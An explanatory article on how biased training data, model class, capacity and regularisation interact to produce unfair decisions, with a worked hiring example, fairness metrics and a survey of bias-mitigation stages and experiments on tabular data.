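# How Model Architecture Shapes Learned Bias and the Choice of Bias Mitigation Stage

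## What biased data, model classes and mitigation stages are

Algorithmic bias is a systematic tendency of a computer system to treat some groups of people worse than others without good reason. Researchers and journalists have found it in software that predicts reoffending, ranks job applicants and recognises faces. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which a training program, rather than a person, works out the decision rule from past cases. This rule is called the model. Each case has features (facts about a person, such as a test score or an address) and a label (the recorded outcome, such as "hired"). If past decisions were unfair, the labels reflect that unfairness, and a model that fits them closely will tend to repeat it. Techniques that try to prevent or undo this are called bias mitigation.

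Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, argues that bias does not come from data alone. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, had blamed the data in June 2020, when an image-sharpening tool turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a white man. He replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. One of Stinson's cases is the formula that set British school-leaving grades in 2020, after the pandemic cancelled the exams. A pupil at a school that had never produced a top grade could not receive one, whatever the pupil's own record. The schools' exam histories were complete, so more data would not have fixed the fault, which was how tightly the model tied each pupil to the school's past.

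*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that if a model's form is too restrictive for some part of the population, a disparity remains however much data the developer adds. It counts data, algorithm and architecture as distinct sources of unfairness. The theorem shows that the model can matter, but not that it usually does. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) compared three kinds of model on five credit datasets, measuring recourse, the changes a rejected applicant would have to make to be accepted. The gaps between groups did not differ substantially across the three kinds of model. The paper concludes that model complexity and inductive bias do not intrinsically govern such gaps, but a null result on five datasets is too little evidence for that claim, and one of the datasets had only 14 rejected test cases from the disadvantaged group. Still, the result is a good reason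 not to assume that changing the model must change the outcome.

### Models and their built-in preferences

A model class is a family of models that share a form. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and accepts anyone whose total exceeds a cut-off. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests, such as "score above 50?" and then "more than two years' experience?". A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units. Each unit computes its own weighted sum and applies a nonlinear function to it before passing the result on.

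Architecture is the structure of a model within its class. For a tree, this is mainly its depth. For a neural network, it includes the number and width of the layers and whether they use convolution (a small filter that slides across an image) or attention (a mechanism that can use information from the other words when processing each word).

Data rarely single out one rule. If every past hire had both a high test score and a degree, and nobody else had either, then "high score" and "degree" fit the record equally well. Which rule the learner adopts then depends on its inductive bias, its built-in preference among such rules. A tree needs only one of the two features and will ignore the other, while a linear model with the usual penalty on large weights spreads weight across both. Stinson distinguishes such statistical senses of "bias" from the moral sense, which is unfair discrimination,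 though statistical bias can lead to discrimination when the preferred rule happens to suit the majority.

A model's capacity is how complicated a rule it can fit. A linear model that receives age as a single number cannot favour the middle-aged over both the young and the old, but a tree with two splits can, and a wide neural network can fit almost any curve. Regularisation is any setting that limits a model to simpler rules, such as a penalty on large weights or a minimum number of people per branch of a tree. A tree that must keep at least 50 people in every branch cannot form a separate rule for a group of 20.

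Chance also affects how biased a trained network is. Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020), in *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, trained the same network from different random starting weights and found that its bias varied much more than its accuracy. A difference in bias between two architectures, each trained once, may therefore be due to chance.

### The hiring example

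The running example from here on is an invented firm that had 1,000 applicants, 600 in group A and 400 in group B. In each group, 60% were qualified and passed a test, which makes 360 qualified people in A and 240 in B. The firm hired all 360 from A but only 80 of the 240 from B, and it hired nobody who failed the test. The labels therefore show hiring rates of 60% for A and 20% for B, although the two groups were equally qualified.

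### Four ways for data to go wrong

The firm's record has label bias, which means that recorded outcomes are wrong more often, or in a worse direction, for one group. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) models label bias as a one-sided process that flips each positive label in group B to negative with a fixed probability. In the firm's record that probability is 160/240, or two-thirds, so rejections outnumber hires among the qualified B applicants. This affects what different models learn from the record. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) recounts a real case, in which an American health-care algorithm used the cost of treatment as a stand-in for the need for it. Less money had historically been spent on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so black patients were sicker than white patients at any given risk score.

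Under-representation means too few examples of a group, or of its favourable outcomes, and these two problems have different effects. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, reduced the number of training examples from the disadvantaged group as a whole, then tested on unaltered data. They measured the gap between groups in the share of truly positive cases that the model accepts. Even removing the group altogether raised that gap significantly in only two of eight comparisons. Flipping labels raised it far more. On census income data with gender as the protected attribute, flipping a fifth of women's positive labels raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.21, and flipping all of them raised it to 0.55. The weak effect of removing examples makes sense if the same rule works for both groups, since the model can then learn it from the examples that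 remain.

Blum and Stangl drop that assumption, and they discard only positive examples from group B. Suppose that six of every nine promising B applicants succeed and three fail. If only a third of the successes are kept, the data contain two successes for every three failures, so the rule with the fewest errors rejects all promising B applicants. This harm depends on the features leaving the outcome uncertain. When the features fully determine the outcome, as the test does for qualification in the hiring example, discarding positives leaves the remaining qualified applicants correctly labeled, whereas flipping labels gives some qualified applicants the wrong label.

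A proxy is a feature that carries information about group membership without naming the group. Stinson describes how Toronto-area school boards filled online classes in alphabetical order and ran short of teachers, so pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. Because of proxies, deleting the group column rarely achieves much. Ceccon and colleagues measure the strength of proxies by training a second model to guess the group from the remaining features. They score it by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.93 for gender in the census data and 0.69 for race in COMPAS, a dataset from a tool that rates American defendants' risk of reoffending. Maximum label bias left the widest gaps in the four comparisons with the strongest proxies. A model can apply a biased pattern to one group alone only if the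 features reveal who belongs to it; otherwise some of the harm falls on everyone.

The remaining kind of bias is biased selection, where how cases enter the data depends on the group and the outcome together. Favier and colleagues suspect it occurred in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax administration's fraud model relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may well have reported foreigners more readily than Dutch neighbours.

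Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, consider outcomes that are observed only after a favourable decision, such as job performance after hiring. A manager who sets a higher bar for group B, and who judges partly on impressions that are not recorded in the data, hires only its most impressive members. A model trained to predict performance from those hires will rate B applicants favourably, and more so the more prejudiced the manager is. A model trained on the hiring decision itself does not show this effect and instead inherits the manager's prejudice. A model trained on the invented firm's labels would likewise inherit the prejudice in them.

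### Measuring the difference

Write Ŷ = 1 for a decision to hire and Y = 1 for a positive outcome. The selection-rate gap is

P(Ŷ = 1 | group A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | group B),

and demographic parity asks that it be zero. Equalised odds asks that

P(Ŷ = 1 | group A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | group B, Y = y) for both y = 1 and y = 0,

that is, equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates. Equal opportunity asks only for the y = 1 half.

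Bias amplification compares a model with its own training labels. The measure in common use comes from Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*. With two groups and one decision, and labels that favour A, the part of it that concerns the influence of group on decision reduces to

½ × (selection-rate gap in the predictions − selection-rate gap in the labels).

Three possible decision rules for the invented firm show how much these measures can differ. All figures are in percentage points, and the gaps are A minus B.

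| Decision rule | Selection-rate gap | True-positive gap, judged by the hiring record | False-positive gap, judged by the hiring record | True-positive gap, judged by qualification | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the record exactly | 40 | 0 | 0 | 67 | 0 |
| Hire everyone who passed | 0 | 0 | −50 | 0 | −20 |
| Hire those who passed in A, nobody in B | 60 | 100 | 0 | 100 | +10 |

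Copying the record gives zero amplification and, measured against that record, perfect equalised odds, but it rejects two-thirds of the qualified people in group B. Hiring everyone who passed fails equalised odds by the same measure, because the record lists 160 qualified group B applicants as correct rejections.

Amplification measures treat the labels as correct, so a model that reproduces unfair labels perfectly scores as perfectly fair. Wang and Russakovsky acknowledge this limit and illustrate it with COMPAS. Its amplification was close to zero at almost every cut-off, but the false-positive rates of the two racial groups they compared differed widely at every realistic cut-off. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) observes that removing amplification only returns a model to the bias in its training set.

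A negative score can mean that the model has reduced the bias in the data or that it has reversed it. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, takes it to mean reversal and so minimises the absolute value of the score. In the hiring example, however, −20 means that the gap has closed, and only a lower score would mean a reversal. Minimising the absolute value there would push the firm back towards its old 40-point gap. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, propose another measure because some earlier ones fail on balanced datasets and others miss negative amplification.

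### Where a correction can enter

Data-level mitigation, or pre-processing, changes the training data, or its weights, labels or features, before training begins. It requires access to the data, normally including group membership. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, class all such methods as independent of the model because they do not require access to it. In practice, some of them still depend on the type of model. *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025), a scheme for documenting mitigation methods, notes that reweighing, which makes some training cases count more than others, needs a learner that accepts weights. It adds that a method for removing correlations with the protected attribute suits linear models best.

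In-processing changes the training objective, the constraints or the learning algorithm, so it requires control of training. Waller and colleagues distinguish methods built for one type of learner, such as trees or neural networks, from methods that work with any type, and expect the general methods to perform somewhat worse. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, says in-processing gives the best balance of accuracy and fairness. Ferrara also calls it strictly tied to specific architectures, which is too strong because some methods work with any learner.

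Post-processing leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its scores or decisions, for example by lowering the cut-off for group B. Tuning the adjustment requires scores and group membership for a set of past cases. If the cut-off depends on the group, applying it requires the same information for each new applicant. A firm that bought its screening software and cannot retrain it may have no other option.

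Intra-processing, a term introduced by Savani and colleagues, means editing a trained network's weights, and it lies between in-processing and post-processing. An intra-processing method takes a trained model and a validation set and returns new weights. Savani and colleagues' simplest version repeatedly multiplies every weight by a random number close to 1 and keeps the variant that performs best while staying under a set limit on bias. *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods* (2022) instead adjusts the weights step by step, following the gradient of a bias measure. Both methods need the model's parameters and held-out cases with group labels, so anyone who sees only a vendor's scores can't use them. Usage of the term varies. Waller and colleagues classify intra-processing as post-processing, while Defrance and colleagues reserve the term for changes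 made when the model is in use, without further training, which would exclude some of Savani and colleagues' methods.

Post-processing can work without information about how a model produced its output, but it depends on the form of that output. Defrance and colleagues note that most post-processing methods for classification need a model that returns probabilities. If screening software returns only "invite" or "reject", these methods have no cut-off to adjust.

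## Theory: why models can differ on the same biased data

### The case against a model effect

With enough data, the choice of model should stop mattering. A learner is consistent if its predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of training cases grows. Trees that may grow deeper as data accumulate, neural networks that may grow wider, and nearest-neighbour rules (which base each prediction on the outcomes of the most similar past cases) can all have this property. At the invented firm, the true probability of being hired was 1 for people in group A who passed the test, 1/3 for people in group B who passed, and 0 for anyone who failed. Every flexible, consistent learner trained on the test result and the group will arrive at these probabilities, and so at the same bias.

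Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, made the argument precise for learners that simply minimise prediction error. A score is calibrated by group if, among the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7, say, 70% have the positive outcome. They prove that

calibration gap ≤ 4 × √((L(f) − L*) / κ),

where L(f) is the expected loss of the score, L* is the loss of the true probabilities given features and group, and κ is a constant that equals 1 for squared error. As the loss falls towards L*, the scores come to match the recorded rates in each group. A companion bound shows that the groups' average scores must then stay about as far apart as their recorded rates. At the firm, those averages would be 0.6 and 0.2.

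The guarantee is loose. An excess loss of 0.01 still allows a calibration gap of 0.4, and for a group that makes up 5% of the population the bound is about 0.9, which rules out almost nothing. In practice, however, Liu and colleagues found scores close to calibrated on census income data and on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, even when the model did not use group membership. The argument fails when the model class contains nothing close to the true probabilities, or when group membership matters to the outcome and cannot be inferred from the features.

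### What the learners converge on

Models that agree with one another do not necessarily inherit the decision-maker's prejudice. Their shared result depends on which outcome they predict and for whom that outcome exists. Rambachan and Roth call it "bias reversal" when hiring data from a manager prejudiced against group B end up favouring group B. This requires three assumptions: outcomes exist only for the people hired, the manager judges everyone's prospects correctly but demands more of group B, and the manager sees something informative that the data omit, such as how an interview went.

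Suppose that B applicants with identical files fall into three equal sets, whose chances of performing well, once the interview counts, are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A fair manager with a bar of 0.5 hires the upper two sets, and a model trained on those hires learns 0.7. A prejudiced manager who sets the bar at 0.7 for group B hires only the top set, and the model learns 0.8. If A applicants have the same chances but face the lower bar, the model will rate B above A, although the true average is 0.6 in both groups. In general the model learns

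μ + E[u | u ≥ c + τ − μ],

where μ is the average chance of success for people with that file, u is what the interview adds or subtracts, c is the ordinary bar and τ is the extra demand on group B. Raising τ cuts off more of the lower end, so the average of the remainder rises. The prediction becomes less accurate as it becomes more favourable.

If the label is the hiring decision, the model instead learns 2/3 under the fair manager and 1/3 under the prejudiced one. It also learns the prejudice if the developer keeps every applicant and counts those not hired as failures, in which case the figures are 0.47 and 0.27.

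If the manager sees nothing beyond the file, u is always zero, and prejudice no longer changes the predictions for anyone whose file still gets them hired. But B applicants whose files fall between the two bars are missing from the data, so predictions for them depend on how the model extrapolates, which differs between model classes. Rambachan and Roth note that discrimination from stereotypes, or from noisier judgements of one group, might have different effects. If the model may not use group membership and the features do not reveal it, the effect can go in either direction.

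They tested the theory on New York police stops from 2008 to 2013, where the outcome was whether a search found contraband. They hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model and selectively deleted searches to simulate growing bias against black pedestrians. As the bias grew, a model predicting contraband among the people searched placed fewer black pedestrians in the riskier half, while a model predicting the search itself placed more there. Both models were logistic regressions (linear models that output a probability), so the bias reversed direction without a change in model class.

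### Two trees and one record

Models trained to predict the same label differ because something kept them from learning the shared target or changed their scores afterwards. A model may lack the capacity to represent the target, or regularisation may hold it to a simpler rule while data are scarce. Training may end after the model has learned some features but not others. Two systems may turn the same score into different decisions. Where several rules fit the data equally well, inductive bias or chance determines which one a model learns.

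The hiring example shows the effect of capacity. A decision tree chooses the split that leaves the labels in each branch least mixed. A common measure of mixing is the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of people in the branch whom the firm hired. It is zero when everyone in a branch has the same label. Splitting on the test gives 600 people who passed, of whom the firm hired 440, and 400 who failed, of whom it hired none. The two possible first splits compare as follows:

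- test: 0.6 × 0.391 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.235
- group: 0.6 × 0.480 + 0.4 × 0.320 = 0.416

A tree of depth one therefore splits on the test. The firm hired 73% of those who passed, so the tree hires all of them, and the gap between groups is zero. A tree of depth two also splits the passers by group. The firm hired every passer in A but only a third of those in B, so this tree hires the passers in A and rejects everyone in B.

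| Rule learned from the firm's record | Hired in A | Hired in B | Gap, in points | Accuracy on the record | Accuracy on true qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of depth one | 60% | 60% | 0 | 84% | 100% |
| Tree of depth two | 60% | 0% | 60 | 92% | 76% |
| Random hiring at the learned probabilities (on average) | 60% | 20% | 40 | 89% | 84% |

Anyone who judges the trees by how well they predict past decisions will choose the deeper one, which is 8 points better on that measure but 24 points worse at finding qualified people.

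Regularisation can have the same effect as a depth limit, but that effect can disappear as the dataset grows. If the deeper tree must keep at least 250 people in every branch, it cannot separate the 240 passers in group B, so it too predicts "hire" for everyone who passed. With ten times as many applicants and the same setting, that branch has 2,400 people and the split returns, whereas a limit of one split would still prevent it.

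The shallow tree is fair only because the test predicts past hiring better than group does. Suppose the firm had kept the same hiring rates, 60% and 20%, but given the test less weight. Say it hired 270 of those who passed and 90 of those who failed in A, and 60 and 20 in B. Group now makes the better first split, with a Gini impurity of 0.416 against 0.457 for the test. The tree of depth one selects everybody in A and nobody in B, a gap of 100 points, and the tree of depth two reduces the gap to 60. More capacity can therefore widen or narrow a gap, depending on which signal the model uses first.

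The deeper tree's behaviour in the original example also requires that the firm turned down most of the qualified B applicants. If the firm had hired 130 of the 240, both trees would predict "hire" for everyone who passed.

### From scores to decisions

The deeper tree's probabilities match the firm's record exactly. The cut-off at one-half widens the gap from 40 points to 60 because it turns a one-third chance of being hired into a certain rejection. A system that hired each person at random, with the learned probability, would keep the gap at 40 points on average.

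Some models assign labels to new cases in roughly the proportions found in their training data, much as a lottery would, but without any random draw. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) changed the label of 30% of the dogs in a set of training pictures to "cat" and trained a ResNet, a common type of image network, until it fitted every label, including the wrong ones. On new pictures, the network called roughly 30% of dogs cats. A classifier that used the best cut-off would have called almost none of them cats, since most dogs in the training set still had the right label. They report similar behaviour in decision trees and in kernel machines, which predict from weighted similarities to past cases.

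Two models that have learned the same probabilities can thus differ in their gaps because one has memorised its training labels and the other has not. But a model can memorise labels only if its features distinguish individuals. In the firm's record, applicants with the same test result and group have different labels, so no model limited to those two features could fit every label.

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out how far a cut-off can push predictions towards the commoner label. They define amplification without groups, as the excess of a model's positive predictions over the actual share of positives. Their data have independent, bell-shaped features, and D measures how far apart the two labels lie. If a share p of cases is positive, the most accurate possible rule over-predicts positives by

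1 − p − (1 − p)Φ(β + D/2) − pΦ(β − D/2), with β = −ln(p/(1 − p))/D,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With evenly split labels the excess is zero. With 75% positives and labels only half a unit apart, the rule predicts "positive" for almost 99% of cases, because the features say too little to overturn the odds. The same thing can happen inside one group whose records are mostly rejections.

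Leino and colleagues call this kind of amplification unavoidable, in the sense that removing it lowers accuracy on the recorded labels. At the invented firm, a model must lose some of that accuracy to stop discriminating.

### When a simpler model is less fair

Simplicity can also make a model less fair, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* under conditions different from those of the one-split tree. In their model, a school admits the top fraction of applicants by score. Productivity depends on an applicant's features and not on group, but the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants rises with productivity. A simple model sorts people into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, as a shallow tree does, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average score. Efficiency is the average productivity of those admitted, and equity is the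 share of them who come from the disadvantaged group.

The theorem shows that for every such simple model, there is a more complex one that is at least as efficient and as equitable at every admission rate, and strictly better on both counts at some rate. The proof constructs this model by splitting a cell, ranking either disadvantaged applicants who are better than the cell's average ahead of the rest, or advantaged applicants who are worse than its average behind the rest. For example, if a college stops reading essays, disadvantaged students with excellent essays have no way to stand out.

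Simplification also gives the college an incentive to discriminate. When the college read the essays, it could learn nothing more about an applicant from group membership. Once it ignores them, it can use membership to partly predict the quality of the unread essay, so marking disadvantaged applicants down benefits a college that cares only about efficiency.

The most complex model is not necessarily the fairest. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which applicants are highly productive only if they have two features. Suppose 80% of the advantaged group have the first feature and 75% the second, against 20% and 25% of an equally large disadvantaged group. If a score uses only the first feature, 20% of those admitted are disadvantaged at any admission rate up to one-half. Ranking by true productivity lowers that share to about 8% at the rate that admits exactly the people with both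 features. A rule can improve on the one-feature score in both productivity and disadvantaged share by first admitting disadvantaged applicants who have both features, then everyone else with the first. This rule uses group membership, which the law may forbid.

The hiring example does not contradict this result because it does not meet the theorem's conditions. Its two groups are equally qualified, so the ratio of A to B is the same among those who passed and those who failed. The depth-one tree also groups only people of equal ability, so it is not a simplification in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's sense. Most importantly, they assume that the school knows true productivity, with no label bias. Ignoring features tends to hurt the disadvantaged group when the features are accurate and opportunity is unequal, but a model too simple to express prejudice in the labels can protect that group.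 Their definition of simplification covers shallow trees and models that drop variables, but not a linear model that uses every feature.

### Weak features and scarce data

Models can also over-predict one label when the training labels are evenly split. Leino and colleagues built such a dataset, with one strong feature pointing towards each label and many weak features all pointing towards the positive one. They trained logistic regression by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps using a few cases at a time. With few training cases, this method gave each weak feature slightly too much weight, and these errors all pushed predictions towards the positive label. With 1,000 weak features, the model over-predicted the positive label by 24 percentage points. The effect shrank as training data grew, as expected from the convergence argument.

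Because this over-prediction comes from a mistake, it can be removed without reducing accuracy. On a prostate dataset, Leino and colleagues kept only the most influential features of a logistic regression. Over-prediction fell from 47 points to 10, and accuracy rose from 53% to 90%. The same method hardly helped on a colon dataset, where over-prediction fell from 23.1 to 22.6 points.

The training algorithm mattered more than the type of linear model. Logistic regression and the support vector machine, another linear classifier, showed the same excess when trained by stochastic gradient descent. Logistic regression trained by a different algorithm, L-BFGS, showed a weaker and less consistent excess, and a support vector machine trained by its standard solver showed little.

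The experiments did not compare demographic groups. The mechanism would produce a gap between groups if many weak proxies, such as hobbies or street names, pointed towards rejection for one group. A screening model trained on a few hundred long application forms would be a likely place to find such a gap.

### Simple features first

Neural networks often use only the simplest useful feature, even when they have the capacity to use them all. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the minimum number of straight pieces a boundary needs to make the best use of that feature. They built data with 50 features, each able to predict the label perfectly. One feature needed only a single straight cut, while in the other 49, positive and negative cases alternated in five bands.

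Shuffling a feature among the test cases shows whether a trained network relies on it. Shuffling all 49 banded features had no effect, while shuffling the simple one reduced the networks' performance to chance. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the banded ones. Even when the simple feature allowed only 95% accuracy and the complex ones allowed 100%, the networks relied on the simple feature and stopped at about 95%.

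The result held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. It also held for four image networks trained on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck. All four used only the digit. This work therefore gives little reason to expect one neural network architecture to be fairer than another. Neural networks differ more clearly from linear models. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, meaning how easily a model can extract it from the input. Linear models showed relatively little preference for available features, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to create that preference.

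The effect on social bias depends on which feature is simplest. In a photograph, skin tone or background may be easier to extract than anything relevant to the decision, and a network trained on labels that partly follow group could settle on it. In the firm's table, the test and the group are equally easy to read. Shah and colleagues use data with no social groups and offer the wider application as a conjecture. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such evidence comes from partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous account, but only for networks with one hidden layer. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that the literature also uses several meanings of "simple" that are not equivalent.

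The optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, also affects the order of learning. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses deep linear networks, which stack layers without any nonlinear step. In these networks, gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first and then the weaker ones in turn, and the time each takes is inversely proportional to its strength. A simplified version of the Muon optimiser learns them at a more even pace. The same architecture might therefore learn a weak pattern that holds only for a minority earlier under one optimiser than under another. Such step-by-step learning has been proved for linear networks and some two-layer ones, but *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the case of deeper networks as open.

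More data can change which feature a model learns to use. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as compression, where a more complex rule is worth adding only if it shortens the description of the data by more than the rule itself takes to describe. The deeper hiring tree saves about 0.28 bits per applicant compared with the shallow one. With 20 applicants the saving is under 6 bits, which may be less than another split takes to describe. With 1,000 it is about 280 bits, which is more than enough to justify the split on group, so more data would teach the model at this firm to discriminate. The paper predicts that more data will sometimes free a model from a crude shortcut and sometimes let it learn an unreliable complex cue.

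Theories also conflict on whether to train longer or stop earlier. In *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025), gradient descent learns the majority's traits first and needs a provable minimum of further training to learn the minority's, which counts against stopping early. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) find settings in which stopping early reduces amplification. They define amplification differently, as the error gap between groups under one shared model divided by the gap under separate models for each group. In their theory, a shared model can amplify the gap even when the groups are equally large, and some gaps persist however many parameters the model has.

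The two theories analyze linear models, including a simplified stand-in for a neural network that often cannot learn even one nonlinear unit, so their specific thresholds may not hold for real neural networks. Together, they make it hard to justify, on fairness grounds, any general advice to train longer or stop sooner.

### Equally accurate models

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, use the title phrase to describe models that are equally accurate on a task but differ in their predictions or in how they reach them. If the firm had hired exactly 120 of the 240 qualified B applicants, "hire everyone who passed" and "hire those who passed in A only" would both match 88% of the record, and no rule based on test and group could do better. The first rule has a gap of 0 points between the groups, and the second has a gap of 60. Because the two rules are equally accurate,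 a tie-breaking setting in the software might determine whether all the qualified B applicants are hired or none are.

That case depends on a coin-flip outcome. Black and colleagues prove that when every outcome is more predictable than a coin flip by a margin of more than c, two randomly chosen models with the same error rate disagree, on average, on a share of people no larger than

(their error rate − the lowest possible error rate) / c.

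In the firm's actual record, the lowest possible error rate is 8%, and the least predictable outcome has a probability of one-third, which is 1/6 away from a coin flip. Two models that each have a 9% error rate can therefore disagree on at most about 6% of applicants. This maximum shrinks toward zero as models approach the best possible accuracy, which is the convergence argument again.

Real models are usually far from that limit. Black and colleagues also show that disagreement among equally accurate models is always between half and twice their variance. Variance here means how often a model's prediction differs from the majority prediction of all the models that the same process could have produced. A flexible model class can raise both accuracy and variance, so moving from a linear model to a neural network may leave more people with a decision that depends on chance. Adding selection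 criteria may not remove this disagreement. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites work showing that multiplicity is inevitable with finite data and that, in deep networks, it persists under additional requirements.

Model class partly determines which of the equally accurate models a developer can find. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) studied the set of all near-best models on three datasets. On two of them, German credit records and health data, none of 1,000 randomly drawn linear models was in this set. A well-fitted linear model might still have qualified, because drawing models at random is a poor substitute for training them.

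Black and colleagues argue that a developer can look for the least discriminatory model among equally accurate ones without losing accuracy, and that the law may even require this in American lending. The search is only as good as the labels used to measure accuracy. Measured against the firm's actual record, the rule that treats qualified people equally is 84% accurate, while the most accurate rule, which rejects all of group B, reaches 92%. A developer who considered only models within a point or two of the most accurate would therefore miss the fair one.

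## Experiments on tabular data

In theory, models can differ when trained on the same biased data, but theory doesn't show how often they do. Lenders, employers and public agencies mostly hold tabular data, in which each row is a person and each column a feature. Experiments on this data can test whether one model class treats groups worse than another class does, and whether that difference exceeds the effect of changing a setting or a random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices).

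### The seven-classifier experiment

Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning*, asked whether a learning algorithm can worsen a bias that is already in its data. They define the underestimation score of a group as the share of its members for whom the model predicts the favourable outcome, divided by the share who actually have it:

P(Ŷ = 1 | group B) / P(Y = 1 | group B).

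A score below 1 means that the model predicts fewer favourable outcomes for the group than the record shows. At the invented firm, which hired 20% of group B, a model that copies the record scores 1. The tree of depth two, which rejects all of group B, scores 0, and the tree of depth one, which hires everyone who passed the test, scores 3. Like bias amplification, the score compares the model with the record, whether or not the record is fair.

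Cunningham and Delany used two small public datasets, one on the knowledge levels of 403 students and one on 440 wholesale customers. They added an artificial yes-or-no feature to each to represent membership of a sensitive group. The feature was present in 15% of the rows with the favourable label and 30% of the other rows. In the student data, 26% of rows have the favourable label, so about 15% of the artificial group has it, compared with 30% of everyone else.

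They then trained seven classifiers from the Python library scikit-learn, leaving almost all settings at their defaults. Three were based on trees: a single decision tree, a random forest (many trees, each grown on a random sample of the data, whose predictions are averaged) and gradient boosting (small trees added one at a time, each correcting the remaining errors). None of these underestimated favourable outcomes, overall or for the artificial group. The other four were k-nearest neighbours, naive Bayes (which treats the features as independent of one another once the label is known), logistic regression and a neural network. All four underestimated favourable outcomes, and more so for the artificial group.

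The result does not show that trees are fair, because the experiment compared unrestricted trees with other models that were partly restricted. By default, scikit-learn's decision tree has no size limit and keeps splitting until it fits its training labels, while its logistic regression penalises large weights. A tree that memorises its labels will tend to reproduce their proportions on new cases, as Nakkiran and Bansal observed, which is enough for a score of 1. Cunningham and Delany warn that tuning would improve the other classifiers considerably, and that limiting the size of a tree could cause underestimation.

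The datasets were also very small. Each test set contained only about ten members of the artificial group with the favourable label, so one more favourable prediction would move the group's score by about 0.1. Because the score is based on the number of favourable predictions, whether or not they are correct, a model could reject every qualified member of a group, accept the same number of unqualified ones and still score 1.

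### Underfitting and rare outcomes

A model underfits when it is too restricted to capture the patterns in its training data. Cunningham and Delany made the neural network underfit by raising the penalty on its weights. As the weights shrink towards zero, everyone's predicted probability moves towards the overall favourable rate, which was 26% in one dataset and 32% in the other. Both rates are below the usual cut-off of one-half, so favourable predictions gradually disappear. The artificial group was affected about as much as everyone else when it was equally common under both labels, but more when it was rarer among favourable cases.

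The same thing happened on Adult, the census income dataset, where 11% of women earn more than $50,000. A boosting model with five trees was almost as accurate as one with 50 (85% versus 86%), but it predicted a high income for only about 6% of women, an underestimation score of roughly 0.55.

Boosting usually starts from the overall rate of high incomes, here 24%, and each tree moves the predictions part of the way towards the labels. Suppose each tree covers a tenth of the remaining distance, and some people have a 60% chance of a high income. After five trees, the model puts their chance at about 39% and predicts a low income for all of them, but after 50 trees it puts their chance close to 60% and predicts a high income. Early on, the model therefore predicts a high income only for people with very strong signs of one, and in Adult few of them are women.

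Cunningham and Delany also compared two decision trees on a reduced version of the COMPAS data, which contained the records of 7,214 American defendants. One tree had 30 leaves (the end points of its branches), with about 160 training cases per leaf, and the other had 1,349 leaves, with fewer than four cases in each. The small tree was more accurate on new cases, but it underestimated reoffending more than the large tree did, especially among white defendants. Underestimating an outcome harms a group only when the outcome is desirable. Reoffending is undesirable, so the error made the small tree too lenient, especially towards white defendants.

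Underfitting can also help the disadvantaged group. A restricted tree predicts the majority outcome for everyone in a leaf, so it predicts no favourable outcomes in a leaf where most people were rejected. At the invented firm, most people who passed the test had been hired, so the shallow tree helped group B.

Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021) retested the same seven types of classifier in *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, this time tuning them and taking the median of 20 repetitions. They used simulated data on 5,000 college applicants and varied the strength of regularisation in four of the models: a decision tree, gradient boosting, logistic regression and a neural network. Stronger regularisation increased underestimation in all four, so tree models were not exempt. Adding noise to the applicants' test scores also increased it, as expected from Leino and colleagues'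 formula. This is the closest available check on the original result, although the two studies share an author and these tests used only simulated data.

### Real and simulated decisions

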